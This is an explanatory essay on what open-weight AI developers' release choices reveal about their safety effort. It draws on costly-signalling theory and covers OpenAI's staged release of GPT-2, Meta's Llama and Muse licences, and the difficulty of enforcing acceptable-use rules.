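# What Open-Weight Developers' Release Choices Show About Their Safety Effort: Withheld Weights, Staged Release and Licences

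## What a release choice can show about safety effort

An AI language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. Anyone who has the finished file can run the model. Some developers keep the file private and sell access. A user of Anthropic's Claude, for instance, sends text to a server and gets text back. Other developers put the file on the internet, as Meta did with its Llama models and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.AI did with theirs. These models have open weights, which means anyone can download, run and modify them.

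People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong because most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, which has a business interest in open weights. It begins with the benefits of open weights, which are real. Researchers can look inside the model and test the developer's claims about it. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to anybody, and speakers of a language that no big company serves can adapt it. When a developer holds something back, other people therefore lose out as well as the developer.

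A company can keep a model private and publish its weights later, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published them. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper on how to govern open-weight models, describes this as "no undo button". A company can still withdraw access to a model it hosts. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a day later the company suspended access for every user, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have stopped people from running copies they had already downloaded.

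A hosted service also has safeguards outside the model. The developer's software can screen each request before the model processes it and each answer before the user reads it. Staff can look for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and swap in a repaired model overnight. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of these safeguards, because they are part of the developer's service.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this safeguard is released with the model because it is part of the weights. But anyone who has the weights can change them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a paper that presents software for measuring how dangerous open models become once their safeguards are removed, points out that this attack is possible only against open models, because users of closed models cannot access the weights. Tse and colleagues add that even harmless fine-tuning (further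 training on new data) can accidentally weaken refusals, and that a developer's later fix protects only the users who choose to install it. They also say that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

A developer therefore has to take most of its precautions against misuse before it uploads the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the main precautions as testing for the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, and filtering the training data. It also calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation, since prevention will sometimes fail.

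Outsiders mostly cannot find out directly how much of this work a given developer does. Developers seldom publish their safety budgets, and a published figure would not show what the company had counted as safety. Published test results have been patchy too. In July 2025 *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reported that Meta generally gave no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models, and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for any of its models. A company that publishes no tests may still have run some. But everyone can see which parts of a release the developer held back, how long it waited, what licence it attached and what it promised never to publish. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that any visible act by an AI developer can carry information about its safety effort, whether or not the company meant it to.

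### Costly signals and cheap talk

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced an economic theory of when an action reveals something that the actor knows and the audience does not. Its setting is hiring, where an employer can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is. In Spence's example, Group I workers are worth 1 to the employer and Group II workers are worth 2. Education does not affect their productivity, but it costs effort and money. It costs Group I workers twice as much, with *y* units of education costing them *y* and Group II workers *y*/2.

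Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. Workers will choose either zero or exactly *y\**, because any other amount includes education that doesn't raise their wage. Reaching *y\** raises the wage by 1. Group I workers stay out if their cost, *y\**, is more than 1. Group II workers get the education if their cost, *y\**/2, is less than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. For any requirement between 1 and 2, the employer can therefore infer productivity from the diploma without error. In general, a signal separates two types of sender when its cost exceeds the benefit for the type that lacks the quality and is below the benefit for the type that has it.

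An AI developer can be compared to the applicant. The hidden quality is serious investment in safety, the visible action might be a three-month delay before publishing weights, and the wage is whatever a reputation for care brings in, such as customers, recruits and more lenient regulation. The delay may be less of a burden for a careful developer because its testers can use the time and because it may value avoiding the harm its model could do. A careless developer gets neither benefit and only loses users during the delay. If these differences are small or absent, both kinds of developer will delay or neither will, and an observer learns nothing from a delay, however large the resulting losses.

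In Spence's model, any education requirement between 1 and 2 works equally well, so the amount that counts as a signal depends on what the audience has come to expect. A trait can also signal one quality and be useless as a signal of another. A long delay before a model's release might reflect thorough or slow engineering and have little to do with safety. Spence also assumed that applicants enter the job market too rarely to have a reputation to protect. AI developers release models repeatedly, which makes their promises somewhat more credible than a job applicant's would be.

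The opposite of a costly signal is cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make without sacrificing anything, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still convey information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth falls in. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on cheap talk, the sender can reveal everything and be believed when both sides want the same thing, but talk conveys nothing when one side's gain is the other's loss.

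AI developers and the public share some interests but not all. Neither wants a catastrophe, but every developer would like to look safer than it is. So a statement such as "we take biological risks seriously" may carry a little information, but it will not help anyone tell a good safety programme from a mediocre one. Rosenstock goes further and holds that declarations of ethical commitment cannot, on their own, signal ethical intent. That seems slightly too strong as theory, but about right as a working rule for reading company announcements.

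Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. At the verifiable end, a sender can stay silent but cannot lie. Open weights move some statements towards that end, because a sceptic can download the model and repeat the test. Other statements become no easier to verify. An acceptable-use policy, the part of a licence that lists forbidden uses of a model, is easy to write, and the developer cannot see whether people break it on their own computers.

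### Four kinds of cost

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought this theory to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They sort costly signals into four kinds, following a scheme that the political scientist Kai Quek developed for threats between states in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek gets the four kinds by combining two distinctions, whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the final cost depends on what the sender does next.

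| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example from a model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Before or at the time of the signal | No | Money spent on testing |
| Installment | Later, for as long as the choice lasts | No | Users lost during a delay |
| Reducible | Before or at the time of the signal | Yes, the sender can win it back | Buyers who leave over a restriction and return once it proves sound |
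| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only on breaking its word | Reputation lost by publishing a model the developer had promised to withhold |

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay if it backs down. That definition fits only the last row of the table. Money spent on testing, for example, is gone whether or not the company later keeps its commitments, so the table is a better guide than the definition.

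Real actions usually combine more than one kind of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost. A delayed release is similar, because the developer pays for testing up front and then loses users every week. Installment costs have a weakness as signals, because the sender can often stop incurring them. A developer can end a delay at any time, for example. Quek therefore suggests that such signals may need the support of a public promise. Many AI companies have made promises of this type by publishing frameworks built on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments, under which a set level of dangerous capability triggers a set response.

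Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a story in which one country threatens another over territory, varying the kind of cost behind the threat and setting its size at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low, while sunk, installment and tied-hands costs did so only when they were high. The experiment tested what persuades people in a stylised story about war, and a signal can persuade people without being reliable. Still, the results suggest that small sacrifices by an AI company will impress few observers unless the company stands to recover them by keeping its word.

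The best-known case in *Decoding Intentions* is Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. Anthropic had an early version in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but did not release it until March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner count the delay as an installment cost because the company gave up revenue. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they write that the delay showed Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said on a podcast, as NDTV reported, that the decision was "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He thought the world had probably gained "a few months".

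Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is a decent example, but the estimates of its cost and benefit both come from the man who made it. Outsiders could not inspect the unreleased model, so they have to trust that it was good enough to win the market Anthropic says it gave up. Claude was also a hosted product rather than an open-weight release, so Anthropic could have withdrawn it after a bad launch.

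Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the report appeared. Axios (2023) noted press accounts that the report was one source of tension between the board and Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the board dismissed and soon had to reinstate. Companies evidently care how outsiders interpret their release decisions, which gives them a reason to make those decisions for the sake of appearances.

Patell and Guest (2026) develop that worry in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to crush them. They argue that sunk and installment costs are weak signals here, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from looking harmless than a peaceful one does. It would accept the same costs, wait until it had the upper hand, and then attack. They also observe that a sender can change. Its leaders may leave or come to want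 different things, and a signal that was honest when sent then stops being a guide to what the sender will do. An AI company stands to gain much less from a good name than a state would from world dominance, so faking should be less common among developers. The point about change applies fully to developers, so a delay in 2024 is evidence about the company as it was then.

### How much a delay should change an observer's mind

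Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a release choice should change an observer's estimate of a developer's safety effort. In an invented example, 30 of 100 developers invest seriously in safety. An observer who knows nothing else about a developer should put the chance that it does so at 30%.

Suppose that 60% of the serious investors would delay a release, and so would 40% of the others, perhaps because a delay lets them sell a hosted version first. Then 18 serious developers delay and 28 others do. Of the 46 that delay, 18 are serious:

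P(serious | delay) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 39%

The delay raises the estimate only slightly, from 30% to 39%. If waiting would hurt the non-investors so badly that only 10% of them delay, then seven of them delay alongside the same 18 serious developers, and the estimate becomes 18 out of 25, or 72%.

The two versions differ only in the share of careless companies that would also have delayed, so that share is the number to look for when reading a release decision. If careless companies delay as often as serious ones, the estimate stays at 30%. A decision not to delay is also evidence, and it lowers the estimate to 22% in the first version and 16% in the second.

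Two weak signals together can be stronger evidence than one. If a second restraint is also 1.5 times as likely among serious developers as among others, the 39% rises to 49%. But this holds only if the two restraints are independent, and often they won't be. A company that delays releasing its weights to protect subscription income may withhold its best features for the same reason, so an observer who treats the two restraints as separate evidence would be double counting.

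These percentages also change over time. Rosenstock lists "gamification" among the problems for signals in AI, meaning that once people know a signal earns a reward, they start sending it to get the reward. If customers and regulators begin to favour developers that delay, the share of careless developers that delay will rise from 10% towards 40%.

### Five questions about a release

These considerations boil down to five questions that an outsider can put to any restraint.

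1. What did the developer give up? Lost revenue and lost users count. A feature that few people wanted, or that did not work well, counts for little.

2. Would commercial or legal motives alone explain the choice? This is the question about careless companies again. If a law requires a restriction, every company subject to it will comply and the compliance separates nobody. Commercial motives are harder to rule out. Anthropic did not sign an open letter in favour of open weights, and The Next Web quotes a critic who put this down to open weights competing "with their corporate economic strategy". Amodei has argued for years that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, so the behaviour can't decide between them.

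3. Can outsiders check it? Anybody can see whether a file is available for download. Whether the developer spent the waiting time on tests is much harder to establish unless it publishes the results or lets someone else run them.

4. Can the developer quietly reverse it? A company can publish withheld weights later, so withholding is always provisional, and it means more if the company has said in public what would have to happen first. A dangerous text that was never in the training data is different, since the developer cannot put it back into copies that people have already downloaded (although those people can train the model on it themselves).

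5. Does it reduce risk?

The first four questions concern what a release choice reveals about the developer, while the last concerns whether it protects anyone. A choice can reveal a lot while protecting nobody. In Spence's model, education sorts workers perfectly without making any of them more productive. David Autor, who teaches the model at MIT, draws the general lesson that people may have good private reasons to produce information whose value to society is zero or negative. A developer that withheld a harmless model for a year would lose a fortune and prove its sincerity to everyone, but safety would not improve, and researchers and small firms would go without the model in the meantime. Conversely, an inexpensive precaution that every company would take may prevent a great deal of harm without showing which companies are careful.

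The effect of a release choice on safety is usually judged by marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues weigh openness against marginal risk at every stage of their framework. By this measure, a developer that withholds a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already free to download. The standard is sensible for a single decision, but over a series of releases, total risk can rise a long way in small steps because each developer can point to the last release as the reason its own adds almost no risk.

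No one can simply count the harm after release either, because the developer of an open model cannot see what people do with it. *Beyond the Binary* cautions that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence of safety. That is a bit strict, since years without a catastrophe are some evidence, but the models released in those years were weaker than the ones developers are now deciding whether to publish.

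## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing a model in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but declined to publish most of it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could often continue for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. The refusal itself made news because AI researchers usually shared their trained models.

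In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate the production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper, the smallest version of the model and some code for generating text, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit who did so first and to give the field time for discussion. It promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

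The idea of releasing the model in stages came later. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI moved from withholding GPT-2 to a "staged release" in May. The stages were meant to give people time to examine each model and see the effects of its release before the next one came out. OpenAI's later account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), treats February as the first step of a staged process, which makes the release sound more planned than OpenAI's statements at the time did.

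| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and the final report |

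(OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower counts for the same models: 117, 345 and 762 million.)

### What OpenAI did between releases

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. Under the standard contract, a partner could use the model only for approved research and had to report progress every four weeks. The partner also had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

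This arrangement let the developer choose who examined its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

The Cornell study had the most direct bearing on the last release. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain used each of the three larger versions to write 300 news stories continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, they asked 200 people to read one story each and rate how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant.

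In November OpenAI said that this small gain made it more inclined to publish the full model. That is reasonable, although one news prompt is weak evidence, and Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. The order of events is more awkward, because the big jump in credibility came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already published in August. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group had judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the same post that released the 774-million version, OpenAI said that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

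Researchers at Middlebury retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, including the manifestos of white-supremacist killers and speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. They generated about 50 texts from each retrained model. Word counts and topic analysis showed that the outputs mostly kept to the ideology of their sources. In a small test, the retraining also made the text much harder for an existing detector to catch. But the detector almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, so the researchers thought that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from an account would be reason to suspect it.

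OpenAI's detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy on a test set that was half human-written and half machine-written. OpenAI judged this too low for a detector working alone, and had suggested in August that a deployed system would need 99.9% or more. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written and a detector were right 95% of the time on both kinds, it would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but wrongly flag 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, that share would rise to about 91%.

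OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues report some discussion of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing code to carry them out. They attribute the discussion, most of which had died down by mid-May, to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning seems to have prompted some of the interest in misuse. They also admit that this monitoring would miss governments and sophisticated criminals. OpenAI was therefore mainly monitoring amateurs, who did not have the full model for most of this period.

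### How long the hold lasted

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated the cost of training a copy of the model. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so a copy might need eighty processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard guessed that copying the model successfully would take at least a couple of months.

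That was a good estimate. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model that writes news articles. Its largest version had the same architecture and size as the full GPT-2. Training it for two weeks cost $25,000, and collecting the data cost another $10,000, according to *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019). By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

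None of those groups had published a general-purpose model of the full size. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience with language models, did so that same month. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links and used about $50,000 of cloud computing that Google provided. Their model scored similarly to GPT-2 on most standard tests of word prediction.

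Withholding a model protects people only until someone else publishes an equivalent one. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, but by that measure the protection lasted about six, so the last stage was mostly a demonstration. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had continued in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

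The hold was short largely because OpenAI had published the method. Anyone who read the paper knew what to build and that it would work, so the remaining obstacles were money, data and some engineering. GPT-3, OpenAI's next and far larger model, was much more expensive to copy, and openly available models of its size took about two years to appear. But training costs fall over time, and in 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

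People who can copy a model may still choose not to publish the copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and planned to release it, but decided against it after talking with other researchers. In an *Addendum*, Leahy conceded that mistakes had made the reported results unreliable, so the model may have been a poor copy. The companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs also held back larger models. OpenAI's example probably delayed the release of such models, though nobody can say by how much.

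The argument that others could copy a model can also become self-reinforcing. Gokaslan and colleagues defended their release partly by arguing that others could do the same. OpenAI defended its May release partly by arguing that many groups could already train a model as good. Each was probably right about the other. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one determines when they all release.

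A leak can end a developer's hold on weights even sooner. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the service began. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) uses the case to show that staged release needs protection against leaks. Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable and fully open. The paper lists GPT-2 as "staged" because OpenAI first released it that way, though anyone can now download it. Solaiman also finds that developers closed or limited access to their language models more often after GPT-2.

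### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Many academics thought that withholding the model was a publicity stunt. Howard, who disagreed, summarised their complaint as being that the model was mainly a bigger version of an old one, and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it secret except to make it sound special. Hugh Zhang made a more careful case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang thought GPT-2's text was too incoherent for anyone to misuse directly. In OpenAI's showcase story about a herd of unicorns, for instance, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang also argued that people resist deceptive technology best when they know what it can do, as they learned to distrust photographs after Photoshop. If OpenAI did want a delay, Zhang wrote, it should commit to a release date.

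Others objected to who was denied access. Howard pointed out that a price of $100,000 would stop small organisations but not a foreign government trying to swing an election, which was the most serious threat. This seems to me the best objection, because it means that withholding the model was least effective against the most dangerous users. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, complained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that OpenAI had shown journalists the full model while researchers working on defences initially got a weaker one. Zellers's team published the smaller Grover models and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it.

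Zellers also had a technical argument for release. Grover could tell its own articles from human ones 92% of the time, while the best alternative detectors managed 73%, so withholding a generator would withhold the best defence against it. Part of that lead came from Grover's size, since a version with 355 million parameters scored only 79.5% against the largest generator. OpenAI then found that RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 of similar size did. Defenders could therefore do much of their work on detection with sample outputs alone, which OpenAI had published in May. They still needed the weights to study, as the Middlebury group did, what happens when an attacker retrains the model.

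OpenAI mostly replied to its critics that it was running an experiment and did not claim to have the answer. Nick Cammarata, a researcher there, said that people who at first favoured release tended to soften once they had thought through the safety concerns. He also regretted the applications that outsiders could not build. His remark appears in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, in which Eric Zelikman defended withholding the model, though he expected others to replicate it within months. Zelikman thought withholding it was valuable mainly because it made people argue about release before the stakes were high.

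### What the delay cost and what it showed

OpenAI gave up little revenue by delaying GPT-2's full release, because it was a research model with no product or subscribers. OpenAI did lose goodwill among researchers. Its larger expense was the staff time spent negotiating contracts, building detectors and monitoring forums, which it could not recover.

The GPT-2 decision is also easier to interpret in one respect, because OpenAI had no product income to protect and no law required the delay. OpenAI later offered its models through a hosted API, and Tech Policy Press quotes its explanation that this makes it easier to respond to misuse. The explanation is sound, but a company that charges for access would have a reason to keep the weights private anyway. OpenAI did publish weights again in 2025, after a delay and further testing.

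Publicity is the more plausible selfish motive. The February announcement brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, and its section on release strategy ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. A laboratory that cared little about safety could easily have made the same announcement, so the announcement alone is weak evidence of concern for safety. Such a laboratory would have had much less reason to do the work that followed, because reporting that its detector was inadequate or that terrorists could adapt its model would bring it little prestige.

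Outsiders could check most of that work. OpenAI published the partners' methods and the detector's code, and after November anyone could test the full model. Outsiders could not check the forum monitoring, or how much the findings affected the decisions. OpenAI kept its promise to report back after six months. But it never said what result would make it stop, except to say in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, so it could have shortened or extended the delay at any point without breaking a promise.

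Delaying the full release probably reduced risk only slightly. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but that would be expected whether the delay had worked or the model was too weak to do much harm. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay by Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later moved to Anthropic. Clark compared the episode to a trader being right about where a market is going but wrong about when.

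## The Llama and Muse licences: rules on acceptable use

OpenAI controlled GPT-2 by deciding who received the weights. Meta tried the same approach with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, announced on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, Meta considered each application separately, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research. The restriction on access lasted about a week, until someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan on 3 March.

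Meta told The Verge that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but it kept the process in place. It also sent takedown notices about copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. The notices could not affect copies that people had already made, and hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. A leak was likely with that much demand, because a single approved person could cause one by breaking the rules.

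On 18 July 2023 Meta stopped choosing who could receive its Llama weights and offered Llama 2 to anyone, including businesses, who accepted a licence. From then on it relied mainly on written rules.

| Release | What changed in Meta's terms |
|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Approved researchers only, for non-commercial work |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Commercial use allowed, with a list of forbidden uses and a 700-million-user limit |
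| Llama 3, April 2024 | Products must carry a "Built with Meta Llama 3" label |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | No rights to the image-reading models for people and companies based in the EU |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | The same EU exclusion, now covering every model in the release |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | A standard permissive licence with no forbidden uses |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Forbidden uses and a label again, plus a revenue limit aimed at hosting companies |

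### What the clauses are for

These licences combine largely unrelated rules, and only the list of forbidden uses is about safety. Meta's policy for Llama 2 barred violence, child exploitation, fraud, disinformation and passing off the model's output as human writing. It also barred some activities that are often lawful but can get people killed, including military work and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. Muse Spark Open still comes with bans on military and critical-infrastructure uses, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026).

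Much of the list of banned uses repeats the criminal law, and someone prepared to commit fraud will not worry about also breaching a licence. The bans on lawful activities add more. For example, an engineer at a water company might see nothing wrong with letting a language model adjust the pumps, but the licence gives the company's lawyers a reason to stop it.

The 700-million-user limit is a commercial clause. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Because Meta fixed the count at the release date, a start-up that grew past the limit later could keep using the model without a separate licence. The clause therefore affected a few very large companies, such as Google and TikTok's owner ByteDance, that were already competing with Meta. Nothing suggests that such companies are more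 likely than small ones to misuse a model. Llama 2's licence also forbade using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta relaxed that rule in Llama 3.1, provided that developers put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

The "Built with" labels are advertising. They could help an investigator identify which model a product uses, but Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that almost no one complies with the requirement to display them.

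Published accounts of the Muse revenue limit disagree. Riley says that companies charging others for access to a hosted copy need a separate agreement once their gross revenue over 12 months exceeds $20 million. Lambert puts the limit at $20 million a month across a company's entire business. A hosting company with revenue of $50 million a year would therefore need an agreement under Riley's reading but not under Lambert's. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms" but gives no figure. Riley's version is more specific about who must pay. Lambert's monthly figure matches one in an earlier licence for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Lambert may have confused the two licences. On either reading, the limit depends on a company's size and not on what anyone does with the model.

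Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and its attached usage policy introduced the EU exclusion, which covered multimodal models, those that handle images as well as text. Two months earlier, Meta had told Axios that it would keep its multimodal models out of the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Axios reported that the dispute was over data-protection law and whether Meta could train on Europeans' data.

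The exclusion restricts European developers but leaves other Europeans exposed to the model's output, which confirms that it was not meant to protect Europeans from a dangerous model. In the Llama 4 policy, Meta withholds rights from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there, but exempts the end users of products that contain the model. A person in Lyon can therefore use an American company's Llama 4 app but cannot legally build their own. Meta adds in its answers to developers that an EU resident employed directly by a non-EU company may use the multimodal models for that company's work, though not for personal projects.

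Neither Riley nor Lambert mentions an EU exclusion in the Muse licence, even though Muse Spark Open accepts images, audio and video. If Meta has dropped the exclusion, its legal position may have changed, but that would not be evidence about its safety work.

Commercial limits can deprive Meta of an exemption in the EU's AI Act, which excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said that limits based on the number of users disqualify a licence, while narrow, proportionate restrictions for safety need not. The Commission thus drew much the same distinction between safety clauses and commercial ones. The loss to Meta is modest, because the most capable models do not qualify for the exemption in any case.

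### What happens when someone breaks the rules

If a criminal group downloaded Llama and used it to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings, Meta would have to find out before it could act, and the group's prompts stay on the group's own computers. For Llama 4, Meta lists web pages where people can report violations, risky output and bugs, but these help only if somebody notices the misuse, identifies the model behind it and reports it.

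Breaches of commercial clauses are easier to detect because the offenders sell something in public. In March 2026 the company behind the coding tool Cursor launched Composer 2, a model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, without disclosing the base model. Even though Cursor was popular, the model's origin came to light only when a user found Kimi's name in the software's traffic, as TechCrunch reported. Moonshot then said that Cursor had permission through a commercial partnership, and Cursor conceded that it should have given credit from the start.

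If Meta did identify the fraudsters, it could terminate their licence. They would then have to delete the model and stop using it, but Meta has no technical way to make them. Meta would have to go to court, and the Llama licences specify California law and courts.

Meta would probably recover little by suing for breach of contract, because damages normally compensate the party that suffered the loss, and here the pensioners lost the money while Meta lost little or nothing. Meta could instead ask a court to order the defendants to stop, but an order is much less useful against an anonymous group abroad than against a company with an office. Meta would also have to show that the defendants had agreed to the licence. People must accept the Muse licence before they download the weights from Meta's Hugging Face page, which Mixpeek, a software company, describes as gated. But others redistribute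 the weights. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for example, is a converted copy whose page names the Muse licence and gives commands for running the model. Someone who gets a copy from a friend may never have agreed to the licence.

Copyright would give Meta stronger remedies, including against people who never signed a contract, but Meta would face two difficulties. First, the federal appeals court that covers California held in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about forbidden bots in the game World of Warcraft, that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is tied to a right that copyright protects, such as copying. Committing fraud with a lawfully obtained model may therefore break the contract without infringing copyright. Second, Meta may not own a copyright in the weights. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence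 Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights and outputs are largely not copyrightable, because an automated process produces them and copyright protects human authorship.

Henderson and Lemley also looked for attempts at enforcement and found no model developer that had gone beyond suspending accounts on hosted services to seek money or a court order over its terms of use. There seems to be no public case since then of a developer suing over a harmful use of open weights, or revoking a licence because of one. In October 2026 Lambert described the Muse licence as unproven in court. He expected many people to ignore it and thought Meta would probably pursue only egregious violations. Meta's takedown notices over LLaMA were a form of enforcement, but they concerned unauthorised copying, not how people used the model.

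Hosted services are different because the provider controls access to the model. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it accused of using stolen customer credentials to bypass the safeguards on its hosted OpenAI models and produce harmful images. Microsoft could detect the intrusion in its own systems and cut off the group's access.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known breach of Meta's use policy became public because the researchers responsible described it in a paper. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported on the paper, published that June by six Chinese researchers. Two of them worked at bodies under the Academy of Military Science, the main research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had retrained an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. They reported that the resulting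 model, ChatBIT, outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured performance. Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at a state-owned aviation company, which the US government has linked to the PLA, described using Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and against its policy. It also said the alleged role of a single outdated American model was irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. Meta announced no legal action. Such action probably would not have worked, because an American court could not force a Chinese army laboratory to delete the model.

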